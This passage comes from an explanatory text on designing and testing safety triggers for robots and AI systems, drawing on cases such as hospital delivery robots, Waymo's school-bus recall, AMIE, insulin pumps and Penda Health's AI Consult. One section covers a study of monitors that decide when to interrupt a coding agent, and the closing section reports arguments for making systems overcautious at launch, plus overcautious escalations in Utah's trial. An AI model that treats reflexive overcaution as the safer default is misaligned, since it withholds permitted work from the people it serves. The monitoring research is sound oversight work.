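In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models for both tasks. Their simulated robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One model proposes layouts, a second criticises them, and the first revises them before the simulation runs. If the robot does badly, the models produce similar layouts; otherwise they try something different. Everything runs on a laptop, so a small company could use the method without sending its safety data elsewhere.

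The researchers generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran every layout 50 times. The robot failed more often on the language models' layouts. Its typical score was higher on them than on the random layouts, but it also had more extremely low scores, so the method seems to have found a limited number of very hard cases. The worst layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs. A safety engineer could turn that into a trigger by having the robot ask for help when obstacles surround it at the start.

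The search can vary only the tiles, the obstacles and the starting position, because the layout format describes nothing else. When the researchers removed the description of the room from the instructions, the models began to produce obstacles larger than the rules allowed. The description keeps the layouts realistic, but it also limits the search to things its writers had already thought of. In a simulated hospital corridor, the search could not find the drip tube unless someone had already included patients with drips in the simulation.

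### Estimating what remains unseen

A log of real events can contain causes that nobody thought to simulate, and it also allows an estimate of how much is still missing. Suppose a hospital records every unplanned stop, near miss and injury involving its robots and assigns a cause to each. After 10,000 events, 12 of them have a cause that appears only once in the log. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future events whose cause is not yet in the log as

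N₁/N = 12/10,000 = 0.12%,

where N is the number of events and N₁ the number of causes seen exactly once.

The reason is that an event drawn at random from the log has a cause not found among the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 12 whose causes appear once. The chance of that is 0.12%, and the next event to occur has almost the same chance of having a new cause. If cause i accounts for a share pᵢ of all events, the expected share belonging to unseen causes after N − 1 events is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected value of N₁ is exactly N times that sum.

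About 12 of the next 10,000 events should therefore have a cause that is missing from the present log. Twelve is a small count, and chance alone could put the true share anywhere from roughly 0.06% to 0.21%. The estimate also rests on four assumptions:

- **The events are independent.** If one power cut makes 30 robots lose their position, a cause that has occurred once appears 30 times and drops out of N₁. The hospital should count it as one event.
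- **The mix of causes stays the same.** When the hospital opens a children's ward, the old log says little about what will happen there.
- **The log includes every event.** A hazard that neither a sensor nor a person noticed contributes nothing to the estimate.
- **The causes have consistent labels.** "Wet floor" may be one cause with three events, or a leak, a spill and a freshly mopped corridor with one event each. Finer labels raise the estimate.

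Even if all four hold, the estimate measures frequency, not severity. It is the same whether the 12 new causes jam a wheel or pull out a needle, and a lethal cause behind one event in a million would hardly affect it. The hospital could repeat the calculation for serious events only, but it would have far fewer of them. If 10 of 40 serious events had a cause seen only once, the estimate would be 25%, a strong reason to keep looking.

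### Waymo and the school buses

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to plan a system's monitoring before they release it, because new hazards may appear and assumptions about the setting may stop being true. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that a recorder in the vehicle can capture scenarios in which the system made an emergency manoeuvre, the driver unexpectedly took over, or the vehicle went to a minimal risk condition. These all involve a reaction by the system or the driver, so a hazard that both missed may leave no such record if it ends without harm. The manufacturer then depends on people outside the vehicle to report it.

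American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025 the road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that Waymo's robotaxis were driving past such buses. Cameras on the buses had recorded the violations in Austin, Texas. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the cars did stop, or begin to stop, but were also programmed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding, its software could conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Stopping for children and making way for buses are both reasonable rules, and checking each rule separately would have found nothing wrong.

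Waymo had updated the cars by 17 November, before it announced the recall. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) cites a letter of 20 November in which the Austin school district reported five incidents that month after software updates. Some of these may have happened before the last cars received the fix. But the district's count rose from 19 to 23 by late January, and the district said, according to Blad, that violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025.

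In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency also wants to find out what caused them. The update may have missed some versions of the conflict between the two rules, or the later incidents may have a different cause. Part of the increase in reports could also be due to schools watching more closely.

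Waymo said in January that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that it was confident its cars did better than human drivers. It later said it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and citations cover only violations that somebody recorded and pursued. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require a rate for each, and the reports give neither.

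The Austin district had asked Waymo for a simpler measure, which was to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. According to the district, Waymo refused. The restriction would have worked even if no one knew why the cars drove on, though it would have reduced service for a few hours a day. When a repair is based on an unconfirmed diagnosis, temporarily limiting the system's operating domain protects people while the manufacturer checks the diagnosis.

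### Adding, rechecking and retiring triggers

After an incident, engineers should first decide which of the four reasons applies. Suppose a nurse reports that the delivery robot has pulled out a patient's drip. Nobody had listed the hazard, and the sensors would not have detected a thin tube. The robot can probably recognise the stand that holds the bag, so the engineers propose a trigger that stops it within 1.5 m of any drip stand. They should then replay the log with the new trigger. On a surgical ward with twenty stands, the trigger might stop the robot in every corridor. A narrower rule could slow the robot and send it along the far wall, stopping it only when the gap is too small.

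The new trigger may also conflict with an old one. If the robot must keep left to let beds pass but also keep away from a stand on the left, it may stop in front of an approaching bed. A set of 13 triggers has 78 pairs, and a fourteenth trigger adds 13 more to check. Waymo's case suggests checking triggers against ordinary driving rules too, since the rule that made its cars move on was meant to keep traffic flowing.

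Triggers can become obsolete too. A trigger for a camera that the robot no longer carries, or for a building site that closed last year, causes false stops and adds pairs of triggers to every later check. But a trigger that rarely activates isn't necessarily useless. A fire trigger may go ten years without activating and still be necessary. Engineers should retire a trigger only when they can show that its hazard has gone or that another trigger covers the hazard in time, so they need a record of why it was added. After removing it, they should recheck the remaining set, because another rule may have relied on it to stop the robot.

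European law will require part of this work from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must follow a written plan and actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, this includes how it interacts with other AI systems. Providers of products that already need such monitoring under EU product law, including medical devices, may build the new duties into their existing arrangements.

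Article 72 does not mention triggers, and a provider could collect data for years without changing any of them. Much of the data must come from the organisations that use the system. Article 26 requires them to monitor its operation and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The nurse who reported the drip works for the hospital, so the manufacturer will learn about the tube only if the hospital passes on her report.

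## How is a trigger tested before people rely on it?

Suppose the hospital does pass on the nurse's report, and the manufacturer writes a trigger that slows the delivery robot near drip stands and stops it when the gap is too small. Engineers can test this trigger in several ways, listed here from least to most realistic.

| Test | Example for the drip-stand trigger | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
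| Check on paper | Calculate the stopping distance and ask nurses where stands usually are | A threshold that is too short, or a rule that does not fit the ward's work |
| Fault injection and simulation | Freeze the camera picture while the robot drives down a simulated corridor | A trigger that fails when a part fails |
| Scripted cases | Have an actor walk past with a stand and a trailing tube | A response that comes too late or that people misunderstand |
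| Silent running | Have a porter push the robot on its rounds while the software logs when it would have stopped | Frequent false stops, and equipment that the laboratory didn't have |
| Supervised live use | Let the robot drive itself while someone walks beside it, ready to stop it | Problems that arise when people react to the robot |

The early tests are cheap and put no patient at risk, so engineers can repeat them after every change. Later tests expose the trigger to conditions nobody thought to include earlier.

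### On paper and in simulation

A check on paper establishes whether the rule would prevent the harm if every part worked as described. A model checker can do some of this, but the people who will work with the machine should also see the rule. The University of York recommends interviews or simulations with staff, especially for requirements about training and about how people and machines interact, but warns that these are not enough by themselves. Its requirements of this kind for an autonomous infusion pump include a manual override and alerts that do not overload staff. Before any code is written, a nurse who sees the drip-stand rule might point out that patients walk around with their stands, and the engineers would then have to recalculate the stopping distance for a moving stand.

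In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and see whether the trigger fires. They might unplug the robot's camera, delay its pictures by half a second, or freeze it on one frame. A trigger that only detects disconnection will fire when the camera is unplugged but not when it freezes, because a frozen camera is still connected. The robot would then keep driving, using a picture of a corridor that was empty a minute ago.

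Engineers need to test the whole machine this way, even if they have already tested its AI model. In *ARC*, a proposal for governing autonomous robots, Eide and Holt (2026) point out that tests of a model alone miss sensor errors, imprecise movement and disturbances that build up in real use. They cite a Google DeepMind benchmark on which leading models from 2025 broke safety constraints for a particular robot body, such as force limits, at least 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a perfect score would still not rule out hardware faults such as a loose sensor.

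### Actors and mannequins

Scripted cases using mannequins or actors can test the whole chain of events, from the first sign of danger to the nurse's arrival. They also let a team stage emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. But they don't fully reproduce how patients behave, because a falling mannequin does not grab the robot's arm and an actor knows what is supposed to happen.

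Actors and patients can also judge the same system differently. Google's AMIE is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Its developers first tested it with trained actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with real patients, who were less trusting than the actors and tended to rate the conversations lower. A patient who doesn't trust a chatbot may not mention the symptom that should fire a trigger, whereas an actor following a script will mention it.

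### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a trigger detects every one of n staged hazards. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

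p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a miss | 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 15 trials rises to 26%.

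The bound's reliability depends on how the trials are run and counted. Tipping the same mannequin in the same direction 15 times is closer to one trial than to 15. Someone must also be able to notice a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report of zero events. Finally, n must be the number of hazards, because a thousand trips down a corridor without a hazard give the trigger no chance to miss one.

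In *CRAB-H*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose certifying healthcare robots one task at a time. Their draft, which is awaiting peer review, works through the example of a robot that moves patients between a bed and a wheelchair. The robot must meet every certified requirement, four of which are triggers, so precise positioning cannot make up for poor fall detection.

| Condition | Required response | Minimum test | Upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect test |
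|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tilts more than 8° from the planned path | Start supporting the patient within 150 ms | 15 simulated events | 18% |
| Unexpected force above 50 N | Interrupt the movement | 20 complete transfers | 14% |
| Patient shows distress | Pause within 500 ms | 30 scenarios | 10% |
| Consent is missing or unclear | Halt and ask for human review | 25 conversations | 11% |

These thresholds are proposals. Eide and Holt did not evaluate a robot and offer no trial data to show that 8° or 150 ms is the right limit. The draft requires zero undetected critical instabilities, but a robot that misses one in ten would still pass the 15-event test about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). Eide and Holt acknowledge this problem and put the upper limit on the miss rate after 15 trials at about 19%, close to the exact figure. They require operators to keep collecting evidence after deployment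 and a qualified care worker to be present at every transfer.

The force test has a different weakness. It requires 20 transfers, but an unexpected force above 50 N might not occur in any of them, leaving the trigger untested. The draft also requires fewer than one needless interruption per 100 trials, but showing this would take about 300 transfers with no needless interruptions. In the distress test, a robot can miss one signal in 30 and still pass, although its true miss rate could then be as high as 15%.

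### Silent running

Silent running, also called shadow mode, shows how often a trigger would fire on an ordinary day, which staged hazards do not. The system receives live data and logs what it would have done, while staff work without seeing its output.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In earlier testing, it ranked an affected infant above an unaffected one 90% of the time. On live data this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two further silent trials. Any trigger based on the original model's score would have been useless on the ward from the start.

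A silent period also gives an early estimate of the workload. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, suggest using it to predict the number of alerts, so that a hospital can change the threshold before staff have to answer any alerts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital evaluation that used results from shadow mode to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found wide variation between silent trials and no clear guidelines for them.

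Silent running can't show whether the response works, because nobody responds. It can also hide misses. If a nurse moves a drip stand out of the way before the robot gets there, the log contains neither an alarm nor an injury, and nobody learns whether the trigger would have fired in time. Silent running is also less realistic when a porter pushes the robot, because the robot doesn't take the path it would have chosen.

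Rare hazards seldom appear in a silent trial. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular emergency, the trial would need about 300,000 patients to observe 300 cases. Developers therefore still need to test the trigger on staged cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for them to document stress tests with abnormal inputs, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants, before they move beyond the silent trial.

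### Supervised live use

Brodeur and colleagues ran their study of AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. Patients with an urgent-care appointment in the next five days typed their symptoms into a chat. AMIE asked questions and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. One of seven specially trained physicians watched each conversation live on a shared screen and had to interrupt it under any of four conditions:

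- There was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment and reviewed the transcripts to check that the supervision was effective. In total, 114 patients started a conversation and 100 completed one. The physicians did not stop any conversation under the four criteria, but they spoke to three patients during or just after the chat. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

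If the study is treated as a test of one system, the upper limit on the share of conversations that needed a stop is about 3%, because there were no stops in 100 conversations. The researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, and the limit for either model alone is about 6%. If the three remarks had counted as stops, the limit for the whole study would be about 8%.

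None of these figures sets an upper limit on how often AMIE would miss an emergency. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers also excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or had mental health complaints. Nobody in the study was sent to emergency care, so n was zero for that trigger. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to handle such a case in the real world remains unstudied. They add that patients knew a physician was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

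The study's eligibility check let in two patients, out of 114, who turned out during the chat to have an excluded problem, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason on the appointment record differed from what the patient wanted to discuss, so a trigger that relied on the record would have missed the problem.

Supervised use can also continue for a fixed number of hours. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt propose at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before a robot in a care institution is given a certain level of autonomy. They say the numbers have not been empirically validated. Even after 400 hours without an intervention, the upper confidence limit on the intervention rate would be 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate.

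Results from live use are harder to interpret than results from silent testing, because an alert that prevented a collapse looks the same in the records as a false alarm. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing patients with and without the system, assigned at random where possible. For systems that act before anyone reviews their actions, they also recommend counting missed and delayed escalations.

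### When experts disagree about the right moment

Each of these tests needs a *reference standard*, a way of deciding when the trigger should have fired. For many clinical triggers, that standard is someone's judgement, and judgements can differ. The two clinicians who wrote the chatbot's crisis rule agreed only moderately when they applied it (kappa 0.513).

Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, found even less agreement about when to interrupt a software agent. Three trained annotators read the same run of 56 actions, in which a Claude agent fixed a bug in an astronomy program. Working separately from the same instructions, they marked where the agent should have paused, reconsidered its approach or explained what was unclear. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two. Krippendorff's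 alpha measures agreement among several people, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.2738/0.2874 ≈ 0.05.

Modgil compared four families of triggers with these judgements:

- **State thresholds** fire when a model of the agent's emotions reaches a limit, such as a "frustration" of 0.7 out of 1.
- **Combined patterns** also use recent actions, such as the same command three times in five steps with at least two errors.
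- **Text searches** look for phrases in the agent's reasoning that suggest it is going round in circles.
- **Model judges** are language models that apply the annotators' instructions to each action.

None of the model judges timed interruptions reliably. The abstract gives the better ones an F1 score of about 0.17–0.40, where F1 combines precision and recall and a perfect score is 1. The detailed results are lower, from 0.09 to 0.22 where a score could be calculated. In the best case, the judge fired at 13 actions and matched two of the five that the main annotator had marked, which gives 2 × 2/(13 + 5) = 0.22. An earlier run with the same settings had scored 0.55.

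These scores look less bad when compared with how well the annotators agreed with each other. The three pairs of annotators get 0.43, 0.26 and 0 when scored in the same way, ignoring which kind of interruption they wanted, so a judge could hardly match all three people. The study covers one run and three annotators, so it can't show how common such disagreement is. One annotator had to start again after marking 53 of the 56 actions as unclear, which suggests that the instructions were hard to follow.

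The state thresholds failed because the frustration score rose and never came down, so they fired on roughly 40–80% of the actions in five runs. Modgil first blamed the agents for not recovering, but later published a correction. The software had no rule that could register a recovery, and the gradual decay built into the score never ran during the replays. All 306 of the project's automated tests had passed. Engineers should test whether a trigger clears as well as whether it fires. Here, feeding in a run in which the agent recovers and checking that the score falls would have exposed the fault.

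People find it easier to agree on how a task ended. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, a model judge and human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded (kappa 0.77). When a hazard leads to a definite harm, testers can therefore count back from the harm to the latest moment when a trigger would still leave enough time for detection and response. They do not need experts to choose the ideal moment. Modgil's annotators had no harm to count back from, since the agent eventually fixed the bug.

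In medicine, *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests judging correctness by a consensus of several experts, additional laboratory tests, or what later happened to the patient. The AMIE researchers used the last of these to judge AMIE's diagnoses by having three physicians review each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. When a system and a person disagree, someone should also check which was wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies.

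If experts still disagree, a team can measure the trigger's misses on the cases where they are unanimous and report the disputed cases separately. It should choose both groups before it sees the trigger's output. Modgil declined to rescore the triggers against the six actions that two annotators had marked, because that set was identified only after the results were known. For each disputed case, the team can report how many experts wanted an intervention. A miss is more serious when nine out of ten nurses would have called for help than when they are evenly split.

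Eide and Holt would leave some of these judgements to people. In *CRAB-H*, evaluators of a safety-critical ability must agree closely enough that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for kappa is at least 0.80. If they don't, the robot cannot be certified for that ability, and a person has to supervise it. Their example is preserving a patient's dignity during a transfer, with a kappa of 0.58 and an interval from 0.41 to 0.75. The draft first presents these numbers as a supposition and later calls them pilot results. The chatbot's crisis rule would also fall short of that standard, so a person would have to supervise that decision too.

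## How many false stops are too many?

A trigger can pass all of these tests and still interrupt people mostly for nothing, because the hazards it looks for are rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The trigger fires in 99% of hazardous cases (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 cases, this gives:

| | Hazardous cases | Harmless cases |
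|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 99 | 4,995 |
| Trigger stays silent | 1 | 94,905 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 51. A clinic with 1,000 cases a day would get about 51 alarms, and at ten minutes each its staff would spend eight and a half hours finding one hazard. Perfect sensitivity would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to about half. The share also depends on how common hazards are where the trigger is used. If 1 case in 10 were hazardous, as in many test sets, about two in three of the original trigger's alarms would be real.

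Every trigger added to the list brings its own false alarms. If each of n independent triggers fires falsely in a share f of harmless cases, the share of harmless cases that at least one of them stops is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 20 independent triggers each fire falsely in 1% of harmless cases, the whole set will cause a false stop in about 18% of them (1 − 0.99²⁰). To keep the total at 1%, each trigger could fire falsely only about once in 2,000 harmless cases. Real triggers are seldom independent, so the total also depends on how often they fire falsely on the same cases. At 1% each, the total would be 1% if all 20 always fired together and 20% if no two ever did. A team therefore has to measure false stops for the whole set, because testing each trigger separately won't reveal the total. SMOF's permissiveness check shows that a robot can still do its task, but not how often it will stop needlessly.

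### Weighing a false stop against a miss

Whether 50 false alarms for each real one is too many depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability of harm if the system carries on. A needless escalation costs C_false, and failing to escalate before harm costs C_miss. Assume for now that a warranted escalation always prevents the harm, and count its own cost as zero. The expected cost of escalating is then (1 − p)C_false, and the expected cost of carrying on is pC_miss. Escalating is cheaper when

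pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

After an alarm from the trigger above, p is about 1.9%. Answering it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless call, which is plausible for a stroke but not for a late linen delivery.

For example, a clinic might use a system to question patients with chest pain before they see a doctor. If a needless call takes ten minutes of the doctor's time, and the clinic judges a missed heart attack to be as bad as 1,000 such calls, the system should call the doctor whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the doctor is so busy that a call prevents the harm only half the time, the benefit of calling halves and the threshold rises to 1/501, or about 0.2%.

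MammoBot, the robot that supports patients during a breast X-ray, shows why each response needs its own threshold. Stefanakos and colleagues describe a protective stop that holds the robot's arms still while the system keeps monitoring. A patient or radiographer can start it by saying "stop". A separate emergency stop disables the motors. Suppose an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, and needlessly disabling the motors while a patient leans on the arms is 200 times as bad as a needless pause. Pausing is then better than carrying on once the probability of injury exceeds about 0.1%, while disabling the motors is better than carrying on only above 200/1,200, or about 17%. Since the robot can usually pause instead, it should disable the motors only when its controller can't be trusted to hold the arms still.

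Engineers can estimate p, but they have no special authority to decide how bad a false stop is relative to an injury. A manufacturer blamed for injuries has a reason to set the threshold low, because the hospital's nurses deal with the false stops. A manager judged on completed deliveries has a reason to set it high. The organisation that uses the system should therefore set the ratio together with the staff who answer the calls and the patients who bear the risk, and record its reasons. Stefanakos and colleagues had clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives define the mammography procedure together. A group like that could also decide how many needless pauses it would accept to prevent one injury.

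### Waiting for a second bad reading

The mammography study's remedy for momentary glitches is to wait for several bad samples in a row, which is called a *persistence filter*. Suppose the delivery robot takes 20 distance readings a second, and 1% of them falsely show an obstacle. If the errors are independent, the filter prevents nearly all the false stops they would cause.

| Bad samples required in a row | False stops | Added delay | Extra distance at 1.0 m/s |
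|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 710 an hour | None | None |
| 2 | About 7 an hour | 0.05 s | 5 cm |
| 3 | 1 in 14 hours | 0.10 s | 10 cm |
| 5 | 1 in 16 years of driving | 0.20 s | 20 cm |

But errors tend to come in runs, because a shiny patch of floor or a smear on the lens affects one reading after another. Suppose 1% of samples are still false, but each false sample has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The robot would make about 72 false stops an hour without a filter and 47 with the five-sample filter, a reduction of only a third. A longer filter would use up more of the stopping distance and still might not help with a smear, which may last all day. A second sensor of a different kind is a better remedy, provided the same conditions don't mislead both.

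The filter can also delay a warranted stop by more than the table shows, because one missed reading restarts the count. If the sensor picks up a real obstacle in 90% of samples, the chance that its first five readings all show the obstacle is only 59%.

Eide and Holt apply the same idea to a robot's performance scores after deployment. A single unusually low score restricts the robot only after a second observation confirms it or someone rules out measurement error. They also recommend that triggers that are usually wrong lead to responses that do little harm when mistaken. This follows from the cost rule, since a lower C_false justifies acting on weaker evidence.

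### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

The cost rule gives every false alarm the same weight, but people respond differently to the hundredth than to the first. Too many alarms cause *alarm fatigue*, a loss of sensitivity that makes staff more likely to miss a real one. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, a survey of intensive-care nurses, cites earlier findings that 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that staff may hear as many as 1,000 in a shift. In a 12-hour shift, that would be one every 43 seconds. The percentage includes alarms that correctly report a harmless change, so it doesn't measure sensor error alone.

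Frequent alarms can strain nurses as well as lead them to miss alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, cites research in which 75–79% of nurses reported alarm-related stress and sleep disturbance. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. It included few studies of this relationship, and a correlation doesn't establish which came first, since exhausted nurses may also find the same alarms harder to bear.

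Some false alarms come from monitors left on their default limits. A patient whose resting pulse is normally 48, for example, will keep triggering a low-pulse alarm set at 50 until somebody lowers the limit. According to the review of alarm exposure, nurses often leave the defaults in place, and one training programme that taught them to set limits for each patient reduced both false alarms and fatigue.

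### Insulin systems that people switched off

People who use a medical device at home can stop using it more easily than hospital staff can stop using their monitors. A *hybrid closed-loop system* for type 1 diabetes combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes, while the user still enters meals. When the software can't continue safely, it leaves automatic mode and the user takes over. This fallback gives the user more work, sometimes in the middle of the night.

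The first such system on the market, in 2017, was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* notes that its sensor needed calibration two to four times a day. The pump left automatic mode if, for example, a calibration was overdue or it had delivered insulin at its maximum permitted rate for four hours. Both conditions are defensible, since a sensor that has drifted could cause an overdose, and a long spell at the maximum rate may mean that insulin isn't reaching the body.

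*Closed-loop systems*, a review of automated insulin delivery and users' experiences, reports that 33% of adults had stopped using it within 12 months and 30% of children within 6. The main reasons were sensor error alerts and other technical difficulties, the work of calibration and finger-prick tests, and too many alarms. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that some groups, mostly younger ones, were using automatic mode only half the time by six months, and that 31% of a diverse group of adults never turned it on. It also lists supply problems, skin irritation and disappointment with the results among the reasons for stopping, so false alarms don't explain all of the cases in which people stopped.

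Medtronic changed the conditions for leaving automatic mode in its later 780G. The pump may run at its maximum rate for seven hours before it exits. It also gives correction doses automatically, which makes long periods of high glucose less likely. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found an average of 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, of which the system started 0.4 and the users 0.5. Users spent 94% of the time in automatic mode. They still did 3.4 finger-prick tests a day, so the improvement did not depend on eliminating the tests.

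These figures come from people who had started automatic mode and were uploading data, so they may leave out some who gave up. The FLAIR trial, which *New closed-loop insulin systems* summarises, is more convincing because it compared Medtronic's 670G directly with its successor, and its adolescent and young adult participants used both. In this group, the newer system gave fewer alerts and kept glucose in the target range for longer, without a measurable increase in time spent too low.

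Most users of other recent systems also stay on them. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed people who started on a different pump, the Omnipod 5. Nine people stopped using it within a year, out of a total of about 100 inferred from the reported event rates. Four people reported alarm fatigue.

### Green, yellow and red at Penda Health

A system can also interrupt less by reserving interruptions for its most serious warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this approach at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes at several points in a visit and returns one of three colours.

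| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concern | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician makes every decision, even after a red alert. Penda set the boundaries between colours by giving the model written examples, and adjusted those boundaries after trying the tool with staff. At first, red alerts fired too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made that rule more lenient but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Clinicians also needed the tick, because without it they waited in case an alert was still coming. Testing also revealed a loop in which acknowledging one red alert started a new check, which could produce another red alert.

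From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it silently for the other half. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

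In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Early on, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Because Penda made these changes together, the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software.

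Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Reviewers still found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick, compared with 54% of those that ended yellow and 68% of those that ended red. The colours didn't predict errors in the choice of diagnostic tests. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 for treatment), and OpenAI, which selected them, also funded and co-wrote the study.

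AI Consult also had an easier task than most trigger sets. The reported effects imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, so an alert had a good chance of being right. A trigger for a rare emergency, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would produce a larger share of false alerts.

Fewer errors on paper did not clearly benefit patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this difference was not statistically significant. One of the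 researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, WEMU, 2026).

The trial also measured how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Expert reviewers considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so poor advice explains few of the refusals. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to act on the alerts.

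### Should a system start out overcautious?

Supporters of overcaution argue that designers should start with low thresholds and raise them as evidence accumulates, because nobody knows a new system's miss rate at launch. They add that a false stop is usually visible and reversible, while a missed hazard may be neither. The clinicians in the mental-health chatbot study took this side when they kept the chatbot's cautious setting. Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals has also produced overcautious escalations.

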